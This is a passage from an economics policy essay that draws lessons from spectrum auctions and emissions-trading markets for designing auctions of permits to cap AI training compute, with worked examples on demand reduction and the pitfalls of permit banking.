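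Nearly a sixth of the spectrum for US mobile phones went largely unused through 2004. In *A welfare analysis of spectrum allocation policies*, Hazlett and Muñoz (2009) estimated that this cost consumers about $67 billion between 1997 and 2003. Their estimate assumes that operators could have used all of that spectrum from 1997, which seems optimistic for new networks. But even half that loss would exceed the total the C-block winners had promised to pay.

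The FCC now demands full payment before it grants a licence. Under the rules in the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026), a winner that defaults owes any shortfall when the licence is next sold, plus 20% of the lower of the two bids. If the licence in the example sold for 100 and resold for 50, defaulting would cost the company 50 + 10 = 60, while paying 100 for a licence worth 50 would lose it 50.

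This protects the government's revenue, but it doesn't put the spectrum to use. In June 2026 the FCC sold 200 licences that had lain idle since its 2014 auction because winners had defaulted or bidders had withdrawn (FCC 2026). Seventeen bidders qualified, and seven won the licences for a total of $3.57 billion after 72 rounds over three weeks. Telecompetitor's *FCC announces winners of its recent spectrum auction* reports that Verizon paid $3.16 billion for 82 licences and T-Mobile $278 million for 102. Inside Towers' *AWS-3 Auction Concludes with All 200 Licenses Sold* reports that EchoStar, the owner of DISH, owed nothing more for former DISH licences because total bids exceeded a $2.9 billion benchmark. By late August the FCC had granted all but one of the licences.

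### Europe's 3G auctions

In 2000 and 2001, nine western European governments auctioned very similar licences for third-generation (3G) mobile phones. Klemperer (2001) reports in *How (Not) to Run Auctions* that the results varied enormously.

| Country | Date | Bidders | For sale | Euros raised per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | March–April 2000 | 13 | 5 licences | 650 |
| Netherlands | July 2000 | 6 | 5 licences | 170 |
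| Germany | July–August 2000 | 7 | 12 blocks | 615 |
| Italy | October 2000 | 6 | 5 licences | 240 |
| Austria | November 2000 | 6 | 12 blocks | 100 |
| Switzerland | November–December 2000 | 4 | 4 licences | 20 |
| Belgium | March 2001 | 3 | 4 licences | 45 |
| Greece | July 2001 | 3 | 4 licences | 45 |
| Denmark | September 2001 | 5 | 4 licences | 95 |

Klemperer thinks the main task of an auction designer is to attract bidders and stop them from colluding. The UK had four existing operators and five licences, so at least one newcomer was certain to win, and nine entered. The Netherlands copied the British format but had five existing operators for its five licences. Newcomers expect to lose an open auction to stronger companies, which can always outbid them. Only one entered the Dutch auction, and it stopped bidding after an incumbent threatened to sue it for damages.

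Switzerland had nine potential bidders for four licences a week before its auction. The government let them form joint ventures, which helped reduce the field to four. The government tried to change the rules, but the remaining bidders objected, and they paid almost exactly the minimum price.

Falling share prices account for part of the difference. European telecoms shares lost more than a third of their value between the British and Swiss auctions, and far more by the time of the Danish one. But a week before the Swiss auction, analysts still expected 400–600 euros per head. When the number of Swiss bidders fell from five to four, the share price of Swisscom, one of the four, jumped. According to a study Klemperer cites, the jump corresponded to a drop of 570 euros per head in the expected price, give or take 320. Klemperer had been the main auction theorist advising the British government,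 so he had a stake in the British auction's success, but the share-price evidence doesn't depend on his judgement.

Denmark sold its 3G licences after the value of 3G had collapsed. Like the Netherlands, it offered as many licences as it had existing operators, in this case four. It used sealed bids, which give a weak bidder a chance because a stronger one doesn't know how much it must bid to win. A newcomer won a licence, and the government raised almost twice what most analysts expected.

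The number of bidders matters for frontier training too, since an auction among about five developers would start with fewer than most of these.

### Buying licences back

By 2016 the FCC wanted to move frequencies from television stations to mobile operators, so it ran two linked auctions, together called the incentive auction. In one, it offered stations money to give up their frequencies and lowered the offers round by round. In the other, mobile operators bid for what the stations would release. If the operators' bids didn't cover the cost, the FCC reduced the amount it wanted to clear and ran both again. It first tried to clear 126 MHz. The stations would have received about $86 billion, but the operators offered about $23 billion. On the fourth attempt, in 2017, it cleared 84 MHz. Stations received about $10 billion and operators paid nearly $20 billion.

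The FCC used the stations' bids to decide which of them would give up their rights, so it didn't have to judge which stations the public could do without. But it had to pay stations to return rights that the government had originally given away. Companies with long-lasting training permits would probably expect payment too if a government later tightened its cap.

### How much is the revenue worth?

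Commentators usually call an auction a success if it raises a lot of money. The money has social value because it replaces taxes that discourage people from working or investing. Economists estimate that each dollar of tax avoided saves society about 33 cents. FCC auctions had raised $52.6 billion by March 2008, and *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2009) puts the resulting saving at about $17 billion.

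A government can increase its auction revenue by making the market less competitive. Suppose the price of phone service is 100 − Q, where Q is the quantity sold, and running the network costs nothing. A monopolist sells 50 at a price of 50 and earns 2,500, so bidders would pay up to 2,500 for a single licence. If the government sells two licences, the companies together sell 66.7 at a price of 33.3 and earn 2,222. Selling one licence therefore raises 278 more, and using that money to replace taxes avoids about 92 in economic losses from taxation. But consumers lose 972, because their gain (½Q²) falls from 2,222 to 1,250.

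Turkey auctioned two licences one after the other and set the minimum price for the second at the winning price of the first. This rule unintentionally let the first winner keep out a competitor by bidding so high that nobody would match the price for the second licence.

Hazlett and Muñoz studied mobile markets in 28 countries from 1999 to 2003 and found that prices were lower where operators had more spectrum and faced more competition. They used this relationship to simulate the effect of the 140 MHz that the UK sold in 2000. In the simulation, the price of a call fell by 13%, people talked 18% more, and consumers gained about $1.9 billion a year. If that gain continues forever, its present value is about $39 billion at a 5% discount rate. The auction raised $34 billion, but the benefit of not raising that money through taxes was only about $11.3 billion in avoided economic costs.

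But the $39 billion gain came from putting the spectrum to use, and Britain would have had most of it by giving the same licences to the same companies. The comparison is therefore little help in deciding whether to hold an auction, though it does show the danger of holding spectrum back to raise the price. Belgium and Greece each failed to sell one licence at the minimum price. Hazlett and Muñoz estimated that this cost Belgian consumers between $1.3 billion and $2.2 billion, depending on whether a new company would have used the spectrum or existing ones would have shared it. The tax saving from the whole auction was only about $136 million. Klemperer saw no obvious reason to criticise the minimum prices, but he was mainly comparing revenue.

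### Do the licences reach the best users?

Economists' main argument for auctions is that the company that can do most with a licence will bid the most. There is little evidence for this, because nobody outside a company knows what a licence is worth to it. Klemperer said he couldn't assess whether the 3G auctions had given licences to the companies that could do most with them, though he saw no obvious inefficiency. In a later comment, he argued that the British bids were consistent with an efficient result, which is weaker than showing that the result was efficient.

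Fox and Bajari tried to estimate the values of US licences from who won them. They assumed that no two winners could have increased the total value by swapping a pair of licences. That assumption makes the calculation possible, but it also rules out one kind of inefficiency from the start.

The failures of spectrum auctions are easier to identify than their achievements. The C-block winners made the highest bids, but most of them never built a network. Lotteries were worse, because they could give a license to someone who had no interest in building one. Auctions are probably better than the alternatives at finding good users, provided the bidders have to pay.

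### What did consumers get?

Hazlett, Muñoz and Avanzini (2012) concluded in *What Really Matters in Spectrum Allocation Design* that governments should let rival companies get plenty of spectrum quickly and worry less about what those companies pay. A version of the paper compared 29 countries and found that more spectrum and more competition lowered prices and increased phone use, but that holding auctions did not in itself do either.

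Whether high payments harm consumers is disputed. The traditional view is that they don't, because a company can't recover the money whatever it does next. If extending a network costs 100 and brings in 120, the company gains 20 by extending it, whether the licence cost 10 or 1,000. Sims, in *Do spectrum costs have any effect on consumer prices?*, compared the company to a landlord who overpays for a house and still can't charge more than the market rent.

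GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, disagrees. Its report *The impact of spectrum prices* (2019) found that high spectrum costs played a significant role in slowing 4G networks in developed countries between 2010 and 2017. Bahia's *The impact of spectrum assignment policies on consumer welfare* reported that spectrum that was costlier, scarcer or released later affected coverage and quality across 64 countries. Bahia is a GSMA economist, so the two findings are not independent, and GSMA's members would benefit from lower fees. Governments short of money may also charge more for licences in countries where operators would have invested less anyway.

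The traditional argument that licence fees are a sunk cost, and so don't affect investment, doesn't always hold. A company that has spent its cash on a licence may be unable to borrow to build masts, and one that expects high fees at the next renewal has less reason to build. Annual fees are also not a sunk cost if the company can avoid them by returning the licence. GSMA's *Spectrum Pricing and Renewals in Europe* (2025) attributes much of what European operators pay to annual fees, minimum prices and limits on supply.

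Cambini and Garelli, in *Spectrum Fees and Market Performance*, found no significant link between fees and the mobile industry's revenues in 24 countries from 2005 to 2014. That fits the idea that operators can't pass fees on to customers, but it doesn't settle whether fees delay investment, because an operator can keep its revenue steady while it delays a new network. The safest conclusion is that high bids in an open auction do less damage than high prices created by withholding spectrum.

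### What is different about AI training

Spectrum regulators ration frequencies to prevent interference and otherwise want companies to use as much as possible. The next large US sale, of upper C-band frequencies, must be ready by July 2027 and could raise between $30 billion and $75 billion. The R Street Institute's *The Airwaves Are Going on Sale Again* argues that the FCC should prioritize getting as much bandwidth as possible onto the market quickly over raising money. A government that capped AI training, by contrast, would want to keep most of the possible supply off the market.

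Some failures of spectrum auctions would be partial successes for training permits, because the purpose of the cap is to reduce training. An unsold licence in Belgium gave the public worse phone service and protected nobody. If a training permit went unsold, the public would also lose something, perhaps a useful model, but less training would take place. The same would happen if a developer went bankrupt with its permits unused. A minimum price, which Hazlett and Muñoz criticise for spectrum, would be much easier to defend for training.

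A high bid is a less reliable sign of the best user in AI training than in spectrum. A phone call does almost no harm to outsiders, so the operator that expects the most profit is often the best one for society. AI developers' bids would leave out most of the harm to others, so the developer that expects the most profit may not be the best one for society.

Spectrum licenses are also easier to enforce than training permits would be. A pirate transmitter disrupts the service of a company that may have paid billions for the frequency, and that company will notice and complain. Training a model without permits doesn't disrupt other developers' chips, so it wouldn't alert them in the same way.

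## What has emissions trading achieved, and where has it failed?

Emissions regulators, unlike spectrum regulators, want companies to do less of what a permit allows. A government that capped training would want the same, so emissions markets are a better guide than spectrum markets to what could go wrong. The price of a permit rose sixtyfold in little over a year in one emissions market, and permits became almost worthless in two others.

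### A compliance year

The regulator first sets the cap and issues the permits. During the year, each company measures its emissions, often with instruments in the chimney, and buys or sells permits. After the year ends, it surrenders one permit for every tonne it emitted, or pays a fine if it has too few.

Companies in the European system had until the end of April to cover their emissions with permits (Bayer and Aklin, 2020, *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*). The fine for each missing tonne was €40 until 2007 and €100 from 2008. Suppose a factory receives 100,000 permits and emits 110,000 tonnes. If permits cost €70, it will buy the missing ones for €700,000 rather than pay a fine of €1 million. If permits cost more than €100, it would rather pay the fine, which would then act as a price ceiling. A regulator that wants the cap to hold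 therefore has to require companies to hand over the missing permits as well as pay the fine.

Collecting permits after the fact suits pollution, because a factory can make up for an extra tonne this year by emitting one less next year. A developer can't make up for a model that was too large by training a smaller one later, because the first model already exists. A training regulator would do better to check that the developer holds enough permits before a run starts.

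### Sulphur dioxide in the United States

The US sulphur dioxide market began in 1995 with the 263 most polluting coal-fired generating units. In 2000 it grew to about 3,200 units, with a cap of 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, report that power plants cut their emissions from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, while coal-fired generation rose by 25%. The fine for excess emissions was $2,000 a ton, and nearly every plant complied. Estimates of the market's savings over conventional regulation range from 15% to 90%, depending on which rules researchers compare it with.

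Some of the success was luck. Congress deregulated the railways between 1976 and 1980, and the cost of shipping low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest fell by more than half. Emissions at the regulated plants were falling before the market opened. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to cheaper rail freight and two-thirds to the trading programme.

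Congress wanted to protect forests and lakes from acid rain, and some 1990 estimates put the benefits roughly equal to the costs. Researchers then learned how many people die from breathing the fine particles that sulfur dioxide forms. Later estimates put the benefits at $59–116 billion a year and the costs at $0.5–2 billion. By the late 1990s it was clear that deeper cuts were worthwhile, but Congress had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) no power to tighten the cap.

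A bill to tighten the sulfur dioxide cap failed in March 2005. In May the EPA tried to tighten it by regulation, requiring plants in many eastern states to surrender three permits per ton instead of one. Plants could use saved permits under the new rule, so the price rose from $273 in the 2004 auction to a peak of over $1,200 in 2005. Hurricanes and broken railway lines added to the rise, and EPA analysts later concluded that the price had temporarily gone above what supply and demand justified.

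North Carolina and others sued, arguing that unlimited trading ignored each state's duty not to pollute its neighbours. On 11 July 2008 a federal court agreed, and the permit price fell from $315 to $115 that day. The EPA's replacement rule allowed little trading between states, and permits sold for $0.56 in the 2012 auction.

The public did not lose from this, because emissions kept falling, to 5.1 million tons by 2010. But companies lost money if they had saved permits or paid for equipment because they expected a high price. A developer that bought training permits for future years would be taking the same risk. If Congress responded to an accident with a strict per-run ceiling, permits bought for a larger run could suddenly lose most of their value. Developers would bid less for long-lasting permits because of this risk.

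### RECLAIM in Los Angeles

The Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM) has capped nitrogen oxides, which form smog, since 1994. Its regulator, the South Coast Air Quality Management District (South Coast AQMD), told 392 facilities at the start how many free permits they would get each year until 2010. Each permit covered one pound of emissions in a specific twelve-month period and then expired.

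Companies in the RECLAIM program at first received more permits than they needed, partly because a generous allocation won political support, and the cap did not bind until 1999. The regulator warned that permits would become scarce. EPA's *An Evaluation of the South Coast Air Quality Management District's Regional Clean* (2002), which drew on more than 20 interviews, found that most companies did not act on the warning. The regulator's own review, South Coast AQMD's *RECLAIM*, attributes this to complacency. Many operators had got used to buying cheap permits at the end of each cycle, and some put off buying pollution controls to raise short-term profits.

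Then California ran short of electricity. Power plants ran harder, emitted more than their permits allowed, and could not use permits from earlier years. The permit price rose from about $2,000 a ton in January 2000 to over $120,000 in March 2001. Higher prices could not cut emissions quickly because companies need time to install pollution controls, as South Coast AQMD (2001) told its board in January 2001.

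The price of training permits could spike for a similar reason. If a developer needed 500 permits for a run, held 450, and expected $2 billion from the finished model and nothing from an unfinished one, it would pay up to $40 million for each of the last 50, forty times the $1 million assumed earlier. Requiring developers to hold all their permits before a run starts would prevent this, unless the regulator later found that a developer had underestimated its compute.

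RECLAIM still seems to have reduced pollution. Fowlie, Holland and Mansur (2011), in *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?*, compared its facilities with similar ones elsewhere in California that stayed under conventional rules. Between the early 1990s and 2005, emissions fell by 72% in RECLAIM and by 62% outside it. This left RECLAIM facilities with 28% of their original emissions and the others with 38%, a gap of about a quarter. After matching facilities by industry, past emissions and other characteristics, they estimated that RECLAIM had cut emissions by about 20% relative to conventional rules. They found no sign that poor or minority neighbourhoods had done worse than others.

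The estimate assumes that, without RECLAIM, rules in Los Angeles would have tightened at the same pace as rules elsewhere. It also includes fourteen power producers that the regulator took out of the market in 2001 and ordered to install the best available controls. So part of the 20% may be due to direct regulation rather than trading.

### The European carbon market

The EU's system began in 2005 and covered about 12,000 power plants and factories, which produced almost half of the EU's carbon dioxide. National governments proposed how many permits their own companies should get. They had no reliable records of past emissions, which encouraged companies to exaggerate them. Governments also tended to be generous with permits, to protect their industries. The price passed €30, then halved in April 2006 when the first emissions data showed that there were more permits than emissions. By the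 end of 2007 the permits were worthless.

If governments capped training soon, they would have the same problem, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use for training. Requiring reports for a year or two before the cap began would help, but developers that expected free permits would have a reason to overstate their compute.

The EU issued fewer permits from 2008 and let companies save them. Then the financial crisis cut production, companies built up unused permits, and the price was around €5 for several years. The European Commission first postponed the sale of 900 million permits. In 2015 the EU agreed on a more lasting remedy, the Market Stability Reserve, which has operated since 2019.

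When the surplus of unused permits in circulation is too high, the EU's Market Stability Reserve withholds 24% of that surplus from later auctions. With a surplus of 1.5 billion, it would withhold 360 million permits in the first year. If the EU would otherwise issue exactly as many permits as companies used, the surplus would fall to 1.14 billion after one year and about 870 million after two. *A Stationary Mean-Field Model for Carbon Market Stability Reserve* (2026) explains that the EU chose this trigger because the surplus measures the imbalance directly, whereas economic growth, fuel prices and the weather are only indirect signs of it. By the end of 2024, the EU had cancelled 3.2 billion permits from the reserve, according to a Commission statement on Emirates7.

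Prices recovered to about €20 in late 2018, before the reserve started, and later rose much higher. In April 2026, analysts at S&P Global expected prices to average €68 and €72 in the next two quarters. The reserve supported the price when the COVID-19 pandemic cut demand. However, *Tail Dependence in EU Carbon Markets* (2026) cites a 2023 review which found that the reserve may make prices more volatile after unexpected shocks, because it shortens the time over which companies can usefully save permits.

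Now that permits are expensive, governments are under pressure to loosen the cap. The cap currently shrinks each year by 4.3% of a fixed starting amount, which would take it to zero around 2040. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) proposed smaller cuts, of 3.7% from 2031 and 1.7% from 2036, and a reserve that withholds only 12% of the surplus. OPIS's *EU ETS Proposal Softens Carbon Cap Cuts* quotes an analyst who thinks plants could then keep emitting for nearly a decade longer. The European Parliament and national governments still have to agree to the proposal. Euronews' *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market* (2026) reports that eight countries united in November to defend the market against calls for delay.

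### China's limit per unit of output

*The Roles of Carbon Trading System and Sustainable Energy Strategies* notes that China launched a national market in 2021. The market had no fixed total of permits. A power plant gets permits in proportion to the electricity it generates, which, like Bornstein and Bedi's allowances for inference, rewards efficiency but lets the total grow. In 2025 China's leaders said they would start introducing absolute caps in 2027, beginning with industries whose emissions had levelled off.

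A government could start the same way with AI, by rewarding efficiency first and capping total training compute later. China can wait for an industry's emissions to level off before it sets a cap. But training compute shows no sign of levelling off, so a government that waited for that might never introduce a cap.

### How much of the fall did trading cause?

Christoph uses the European market as an example for AI. In Christoph's account, critics declared it dead after the price crash, regulators tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have since fallen by roughly 47%. The Commission now puts the fall at over 50%. Both figures include the effects of everything else that happened to these companies after 2005, such as a recession and the growth of renewable energy. The economy still has a large effect on emissions. Germany's Federal Environment Agency attributed a 5.5% fall in the country's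 industrial emissions under the system in 2025 largely to weak economic performance.

To measure the effect of trading, researchers have to estimate what companies would have emitted without it. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) matches regulated French manufacturers with similar unregulated ones and compares how their emissions changed, using official records of the fuel their factories burned before and after 2005. If regulated firms' emissions fell from 100 to 80 while their matches' fell from 100 to 93, for example, the estimated effect would be a reduction of 1 − 80/93, or 14%.

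That was their estimate for 2005–07, and for 2008–12 it was 16%. They found no detectable loss of output or jobs and no evidence that production had moved to unregulated firms. Trading accounted for about 28–47% of the total fall in industrial emissions over those years. Matching can't rule out every hidden difference between regulated and unregulated firms, and France may be unusual. Similar studies found reductions in Norway but none in Germany or Lithuania.

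Bayer and Aklin studied the whole EU. They used economic growth and emissions from sectors outside the carbon market to predict what the covered sectors would have emitted without the market. From 2008 to 2016, actual emissions were 11.5% below the prediction, with an uncertainty range of 5.4% to 16.9%. That is a reduction of about 1.2 billion tonnes, or 3.8% of all EU emissions. Their method compares power stations with very different sectors, and it can't show whether emissions rose outside Europe.

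Surprisingly, both studies found reductions even while permits were cheap or in surplus. Bayer and Aklin argue that companies invested early because they expected the price to rise. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies of carbon prices around the world and also found that most of the schemes had reduced emissions, even at low prices.

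The 47% fall that Christoph cites takes covered emissions from 100 to 53. If 53 is 11.5% less than they would have been without trading, they would otherwise have been about 60, so trading explains 7 of the 47 points. With Colmer and colleagues' 16%, it explains 10. The true share is probably higher today, because both studies end before the price reached its recent levels, but most of the fall is still not evidence for cap-and-trade.

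The comparison has a more serious problem. The French manufacturers kept up their output and cut the carbon they emitted per euro of value, mainly by investing in cleaner equipment, which is the result climate policy aims for. AI developers that did the equivalent would build equally capable models with less compute. They would comply fully with the cap, but their models would be just as dangerous.

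### Saving permits for later

Most emissions markets let companies save unused permits, which economists call banking. But companies could not carry Europe's first permits into 2008, so a 2007 permit was worth nothing by the end of that year. By contrast, contracts for permits valid from 2008 cost €15–20 throughout 2006 and 2007.

If companies expect a higher permit price next year, they save permits now, which raises today's price and lowers next year's. The table applies this to developers A and B, with their cap of 8 units a year, when compute is worth 20 less per unit than usual this year and 20 more next year. Interest is left out of the table.

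| | Training this year | Price this year | Training next year | Price next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 8 | 20 | 8 | 60 |
| Unlimited saving | 4 | 40 | 12 | 40 |
| Saving of at most 1 unit | 7 | 25 | 9 | 55 |

If developers can save permits without limit, the price stays constant and they gain by training when training is worth most. But next year's total is then 12 units, 50% above the annual cap. That could be disastrous if a catastrophe becomes likely once a year's training passes 9 units, as in the earlier example. Exceeding an annual cap matters little for carbon dioxide, which stays in the atmosphere so long that a tonne does about the same damage whichever year a factory emits it. In the US, saving permits even helped, because plants cut sulphur dioxide early to build up a stock.

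Better algorithms would make saving permits even more attractive. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a permit saved for two years would allow a hundred times as much effective compute as when the government issued it. A developer could save all its permits for two years and then train a model far beyond what the government had in mind when it set the cap.

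A government could instead make permits expire, but this would risk price spikes like RECLAIM's. RECLAIM reduced that risk slightly by running two overlapping cycles, so that a company could cover the same emissions with permits expiring in June or December. The government could also limit how many saved permits developers may use, as in the table's last row, where the total never passes 9 and prices still vary less than they would without saving. Or it could reduce, each year, the compute that a saved permit covers, to match its estimate of efficiency gains. A per-run ceiling would stop a developer from using its savings on one enormous model, but several developers could still use theirs in the same year.

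Some markets also allow borrowing, in which a company uses next year's permits early. Borrowing would be harder to defend for AI training, since a developer could train the model now and go bankrupt, or lobby for a looser cap, before it had to return the permits it borrowed.

### When the cap is wrong

Every one of these regulators except China's, which had no cap, issued the wrong number of permits at some point, and some took much longer than others to correct the mistake.

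| Problem | First clear sign | Main correction takes effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECLAIM: too few permits | Summer 2000 | May 2001 | Under a year |
| EU: too many permits for 2005–07 | April 2006 | January 2008 | Under two years |
| RECLAIM: price too low to encourage pollution controls | 2002 | 2007 | About five years |
| EU: surplus after the financial crisis | About 2009 | January 2019 | About ten years |
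| US sulphur dioxide: cap too loose | Late 1990s | Never within the programme | Over a decade |

RECLAIM's regulator acted fastest when high prices were hurting companies. It let the fourteen power producers pay $15,000 for each ton above their allocation instead of competing for permits. By 2002 the price was below $2,000, and the regulator worried that nobody would install controls. Yet it didn't decide to cut the number of permits by 20% until 2004, and the cut began in 2007. We would expect this pattern from lobbying, since companies often complain about expensive permits and rarely about cheap ones. All three slow corrections of loose caps fit that explanation, though three cases are weak evidence.

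The EU's quick correction in 2008 had a different cause. The first permits expired at the end of 2007, so governments could start again without cancelling anyone's permits. A training regulator could copy this by setting each cap for only a year or even six months. Developers would dislike the uncertainty, since they order chips and build data centres years ahead.

The speed of corrections would matter much more than it did for pollution. If training compute kept doubling every six months without a cap, developers' demand would more than triple in the roughly ten months that RECLAIM's fastest correction took, and grow about a thousandfold in five years. That growth would at least use up a surplus quickly. A cap set 50% above what developers planned to use would start to bind after three and a half months, whereas Europe's surplus lasted a decade because emissions were falling. The price of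 training permits would therefore be more likely to spike than to collapse, unless the AI industry slumped. As the cap tightened, developers would press the government for more permits, and it would need to decide whether the cap was wrong or was working as intended.

The EPA's evaluation of RECLAIM advised regulators to react quickly to outside shocks but avoid large rule changes, which upset the market. These are hard to combine, and the best way to do both is to announce in advance how the cap will respond to particular events. The EU's 2026 proposal includes such a rule, according to ICAP, a forum of governments that run carbon markets. The EU would count on buying emission reductions abroad from 2036. If good ones were unavailable, the yearly cut in the cap would go back up from 1.7% to 2.7%. A training regulator that planned to adjust the cap to model capability could likewise publish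 the formula in advance.

Starting with too few permits would also be safer than starting with too many. A government that has issued too few can sell more the next day, so its mistake causes some delay. If it has issued too many, developers may already have used them. It could buy back the unused ones, as the FCC did with television frequencies, or demand more permits for each unit of compute, as the EPA tried to do for sulphur dioxide. The second method costs the government nothing, but it imposes the loss on permit holders, who might sue. The original law would need to give the regulator clear authority to use this method.

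## How would an auction of training permits run?

Governments often sell large numbers of identical items, such as bonds or emission permits, in a uniform-price auction. Each bidder submits sealed bids for successive units, the highest bids win, and all winners pay the same price per unit. Suppose a government sells ten training permits this way and sets the price at the highest losing bid. Four developers take part, with these invented values:

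| Developer | Value of each successive permit | Permits won with truthful bids | Permits won if A bids for only 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 80, 70, 60, 50, 40 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 85, 65, 55, 35 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 75, 45, 30 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 58, 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Price | | 45 | 35 |
| Revenue | | 450 | 350 |

If everyone bids truthfully, the highest losing bid is C's 45 for a second permit. A's five permits are worth 350 to it and cost 225, so it gains 125.

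A can do better by bidding for only four permits, a strategy economists call demand reduction. C then wins a second permit, and the highest losing bid is B's 35. A's four permits are worth 300 and cost 140, a gain of 160. A gives up a gain of 5 on the fifth permit (50 − 45) but saves 10 on each of the other four. However, the fifth permit goes to C, which values it at 45, rather than to A, which values it at 50, and the government collects 100 less.

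### Why few bidders make it worse

B's losing bid of 35 now sets the price, so B gains by withdrawing it. The price then drops to 30, C's bid for a third permit. If C withdraws that bid, the price drops to 25, D's bid for a second permit, and if D withdraws that too, no losing bids remain. A, B, C and D win 4, 3, 2 and 1 permits and pay only the government's minimum price, or nothing if it has not set one. They can reach this outcome without talking to each other, and none of them gains by asking for more. If A went back to bidding for five permits, the price would return to 45.

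This works only if each developer can guess what the others want, and a wrong guess can be expensive. In Germany's 3G auction in 2000, Deutsche Telekom could probably have ended the bidding by settling for two blocks of spectrum. It held out for a third for about 40 more rounds, then bought two anyway and paid about $2 billion extra, according to *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014).

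They also calculated how demand reduction depends on the number of bidders. Suppose n identical bidders each value the next unit at v − ρq, where q is the quantity a bidder already has. In a uniform-price auction, each bids

v − ρq × (n − 1)/(n − 2)

With v = 100, ρ = 10 and q = 3, the next unit is worth 70 to each bidder. With twelve bidders, each bids 67 for it. With five, roughly the number of frontier developers, each bids 60, and with three, each bids 40. *Demand reduction in multi-unit auctions with varying number of bidders and units* (2014) also found that more bidders or more units significantly lessen demand reduction. However, a government can't easily create more frontier developers, and a cap is meant to limit the number of permits.

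Identical bidders all understate their demand equally, so the government raises less money, but the permits still go to the developers that value them most. When bidders differ in size, the largest usually gains the most from a lower price, so it understates its demand the most. Small developers then win some permits that a large developer values more.

If winners instead pay what they bid, A can't lower the price of its first four permits by giving up the fifth. But every developer then tries to bid just above the lowest winning bid, which large companies are better at guessing. Ausubel and colleagues found that neither this rule nor uniform pricing always raises more money or allocates units better. They still saw an advantage in uniform pricing where a government wants small companies to survive. In US Treasury auctions that switched to uniform pricing, the share bought by the five largest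 buyers fell by ten percentage points.

A Vickrey auction makes truthful bidding the best strategy by charging each winner what its permits would have been worth to the other bidders. Without A, the other bidders would have bought four of its five permits, worth 45, 35, 30 and 25 to them, and the fifth would have gone unsold. So A pays 135 for its five permits, or 27 each, while D pays 45 for its single permit. A government would find it hard to explain why the biggest developer paid the least per permit.

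A minimum price is easier to defend. At a minimum of 44, A would gain 124 from bidding for four permits and 125 from bidding for five, so it would bid for all five. The government would have to know roughly what permits were worth to set the minimum this well, but if it set the minimum too high, the main result would be less training.

### Rules for the sale

Some developers may have no use for permits unless they get enough for a whole run. Suppose D instead plans a run that needs four permits and is worth 236, or 59 per permit. It bids 59 for each. Seven of the other developers' bids are higher, so D wins three permits, pays 177 and can't carry out its run.

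A combinatorial auction solves this by letting D place a single bid of 236 that wins either four permits or none. The government accepts the combination of bids with the highest total, which is 701 with D's bid and 675 without it, so D wins. The drawback is that A might feel cheated, because its bid of 60 for a fourth permit loses while D pays at most 59 for each of its own.

Developers would want long-lasting permits, whereas the government would want to be able to tighten the cap. The government could sell each year's permits in stages. If it planned ten permits for 2030, it might sell four in 2028, three in 2029 and the rest in 2030. Developers could plan around the early permits, and the government could cancel the last sale without revoking any permits it had already sold.

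Only developers that passed a safety audit should be allowed to bid. Auditing them before the sale also makes favouritism harder, because officials decide who is safe before they know who would win. But excluding bidders can lower the price. If D failed its audit in the original example, the price with truthful bids would fall from 45 to 40. Resale buyers would need to pass the same audit, or a developer that failed could buy permits from another developer after the auction.

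Resale could repair some of the damage from demand reduction. If C has won a permit worth 45 to it and 50 to A, C can sell it to A for 47 and both gain. However, the government would not recover its lost revenue, and C might refuse to sell to a competitor.

The government should take a deposit from every bidder and collect full payment before it issues the permits, since spectrum buyers who paid in instalments often defaulted. If A backed out of buying one of its five permits, the government could keep the deposit and offer the permit to C, the next highest bidder.

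Spectrum regulators often require companies to use their licences or lose them. When Congress authorised spectrum auctions in 1993, it wanted to stop speculators from holding frequencies idle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Federal Communications Commission's Spectrum Auction Authority* (2026). A use-it-or-lose-it rule makes little sense for training permits because it would encourage developers to carry out runs they would otherwise skip. If A's fifth permit is now worth only 5 to it, A will train anyway rather than get nothing, but it would return the permit for a refund of 30.

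### What does a high bid measure?

A bid reflects the developer's private profit, not the benefit to society, and it leaves out losses too large for the developer to pay. Suppose a run has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but a company with assets of $10 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. A careful buyer would bid much less if it took the full expected damage into account.

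Auctions also favour optimists. Suppose a run earns 100, a disaster would cost the developer 1,000, and three equally well-informed developers estimate the chance of disaster at 1%, 3% and 5%, so they value the run at 90, 70 and 50. The developer with the lowest risk estimate wins, although the average estimate of 3% is probably closer to the truth. Bidders for oil fields or spectrum face a similar problem, called the winner's curse, but they mostly hurt themselves when they are too optimistic.

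A state-backed company may bid for political reasons. In Austria's 3G auction, every bidder except Telekom Austria reduced its demand at the first opportunity. Ausubel and colleagues report a widespread belief that the government, which owned the company, was pressing it to keep the auction going. A government that wanted a national AI champion could help a developer outbid rivals that would make better use of the permits.

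### An auction that rewards safety

Developers could compete on safety instead of price. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes an all-pay auction, in which bidders pay even if they lose. A developer's bid is what it spends to make its model comply with safety rules. The regulator bars the release of any model that scores below a minimum and pairs up the rest at random. The developer of the more compliant model in each pair wins a prize, such as a tax credit or faster approval.

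Without a prize, every developer that takes part spends p, the cost of reaching the minimum. With a prize worth v to the developer, its best bid is

p + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

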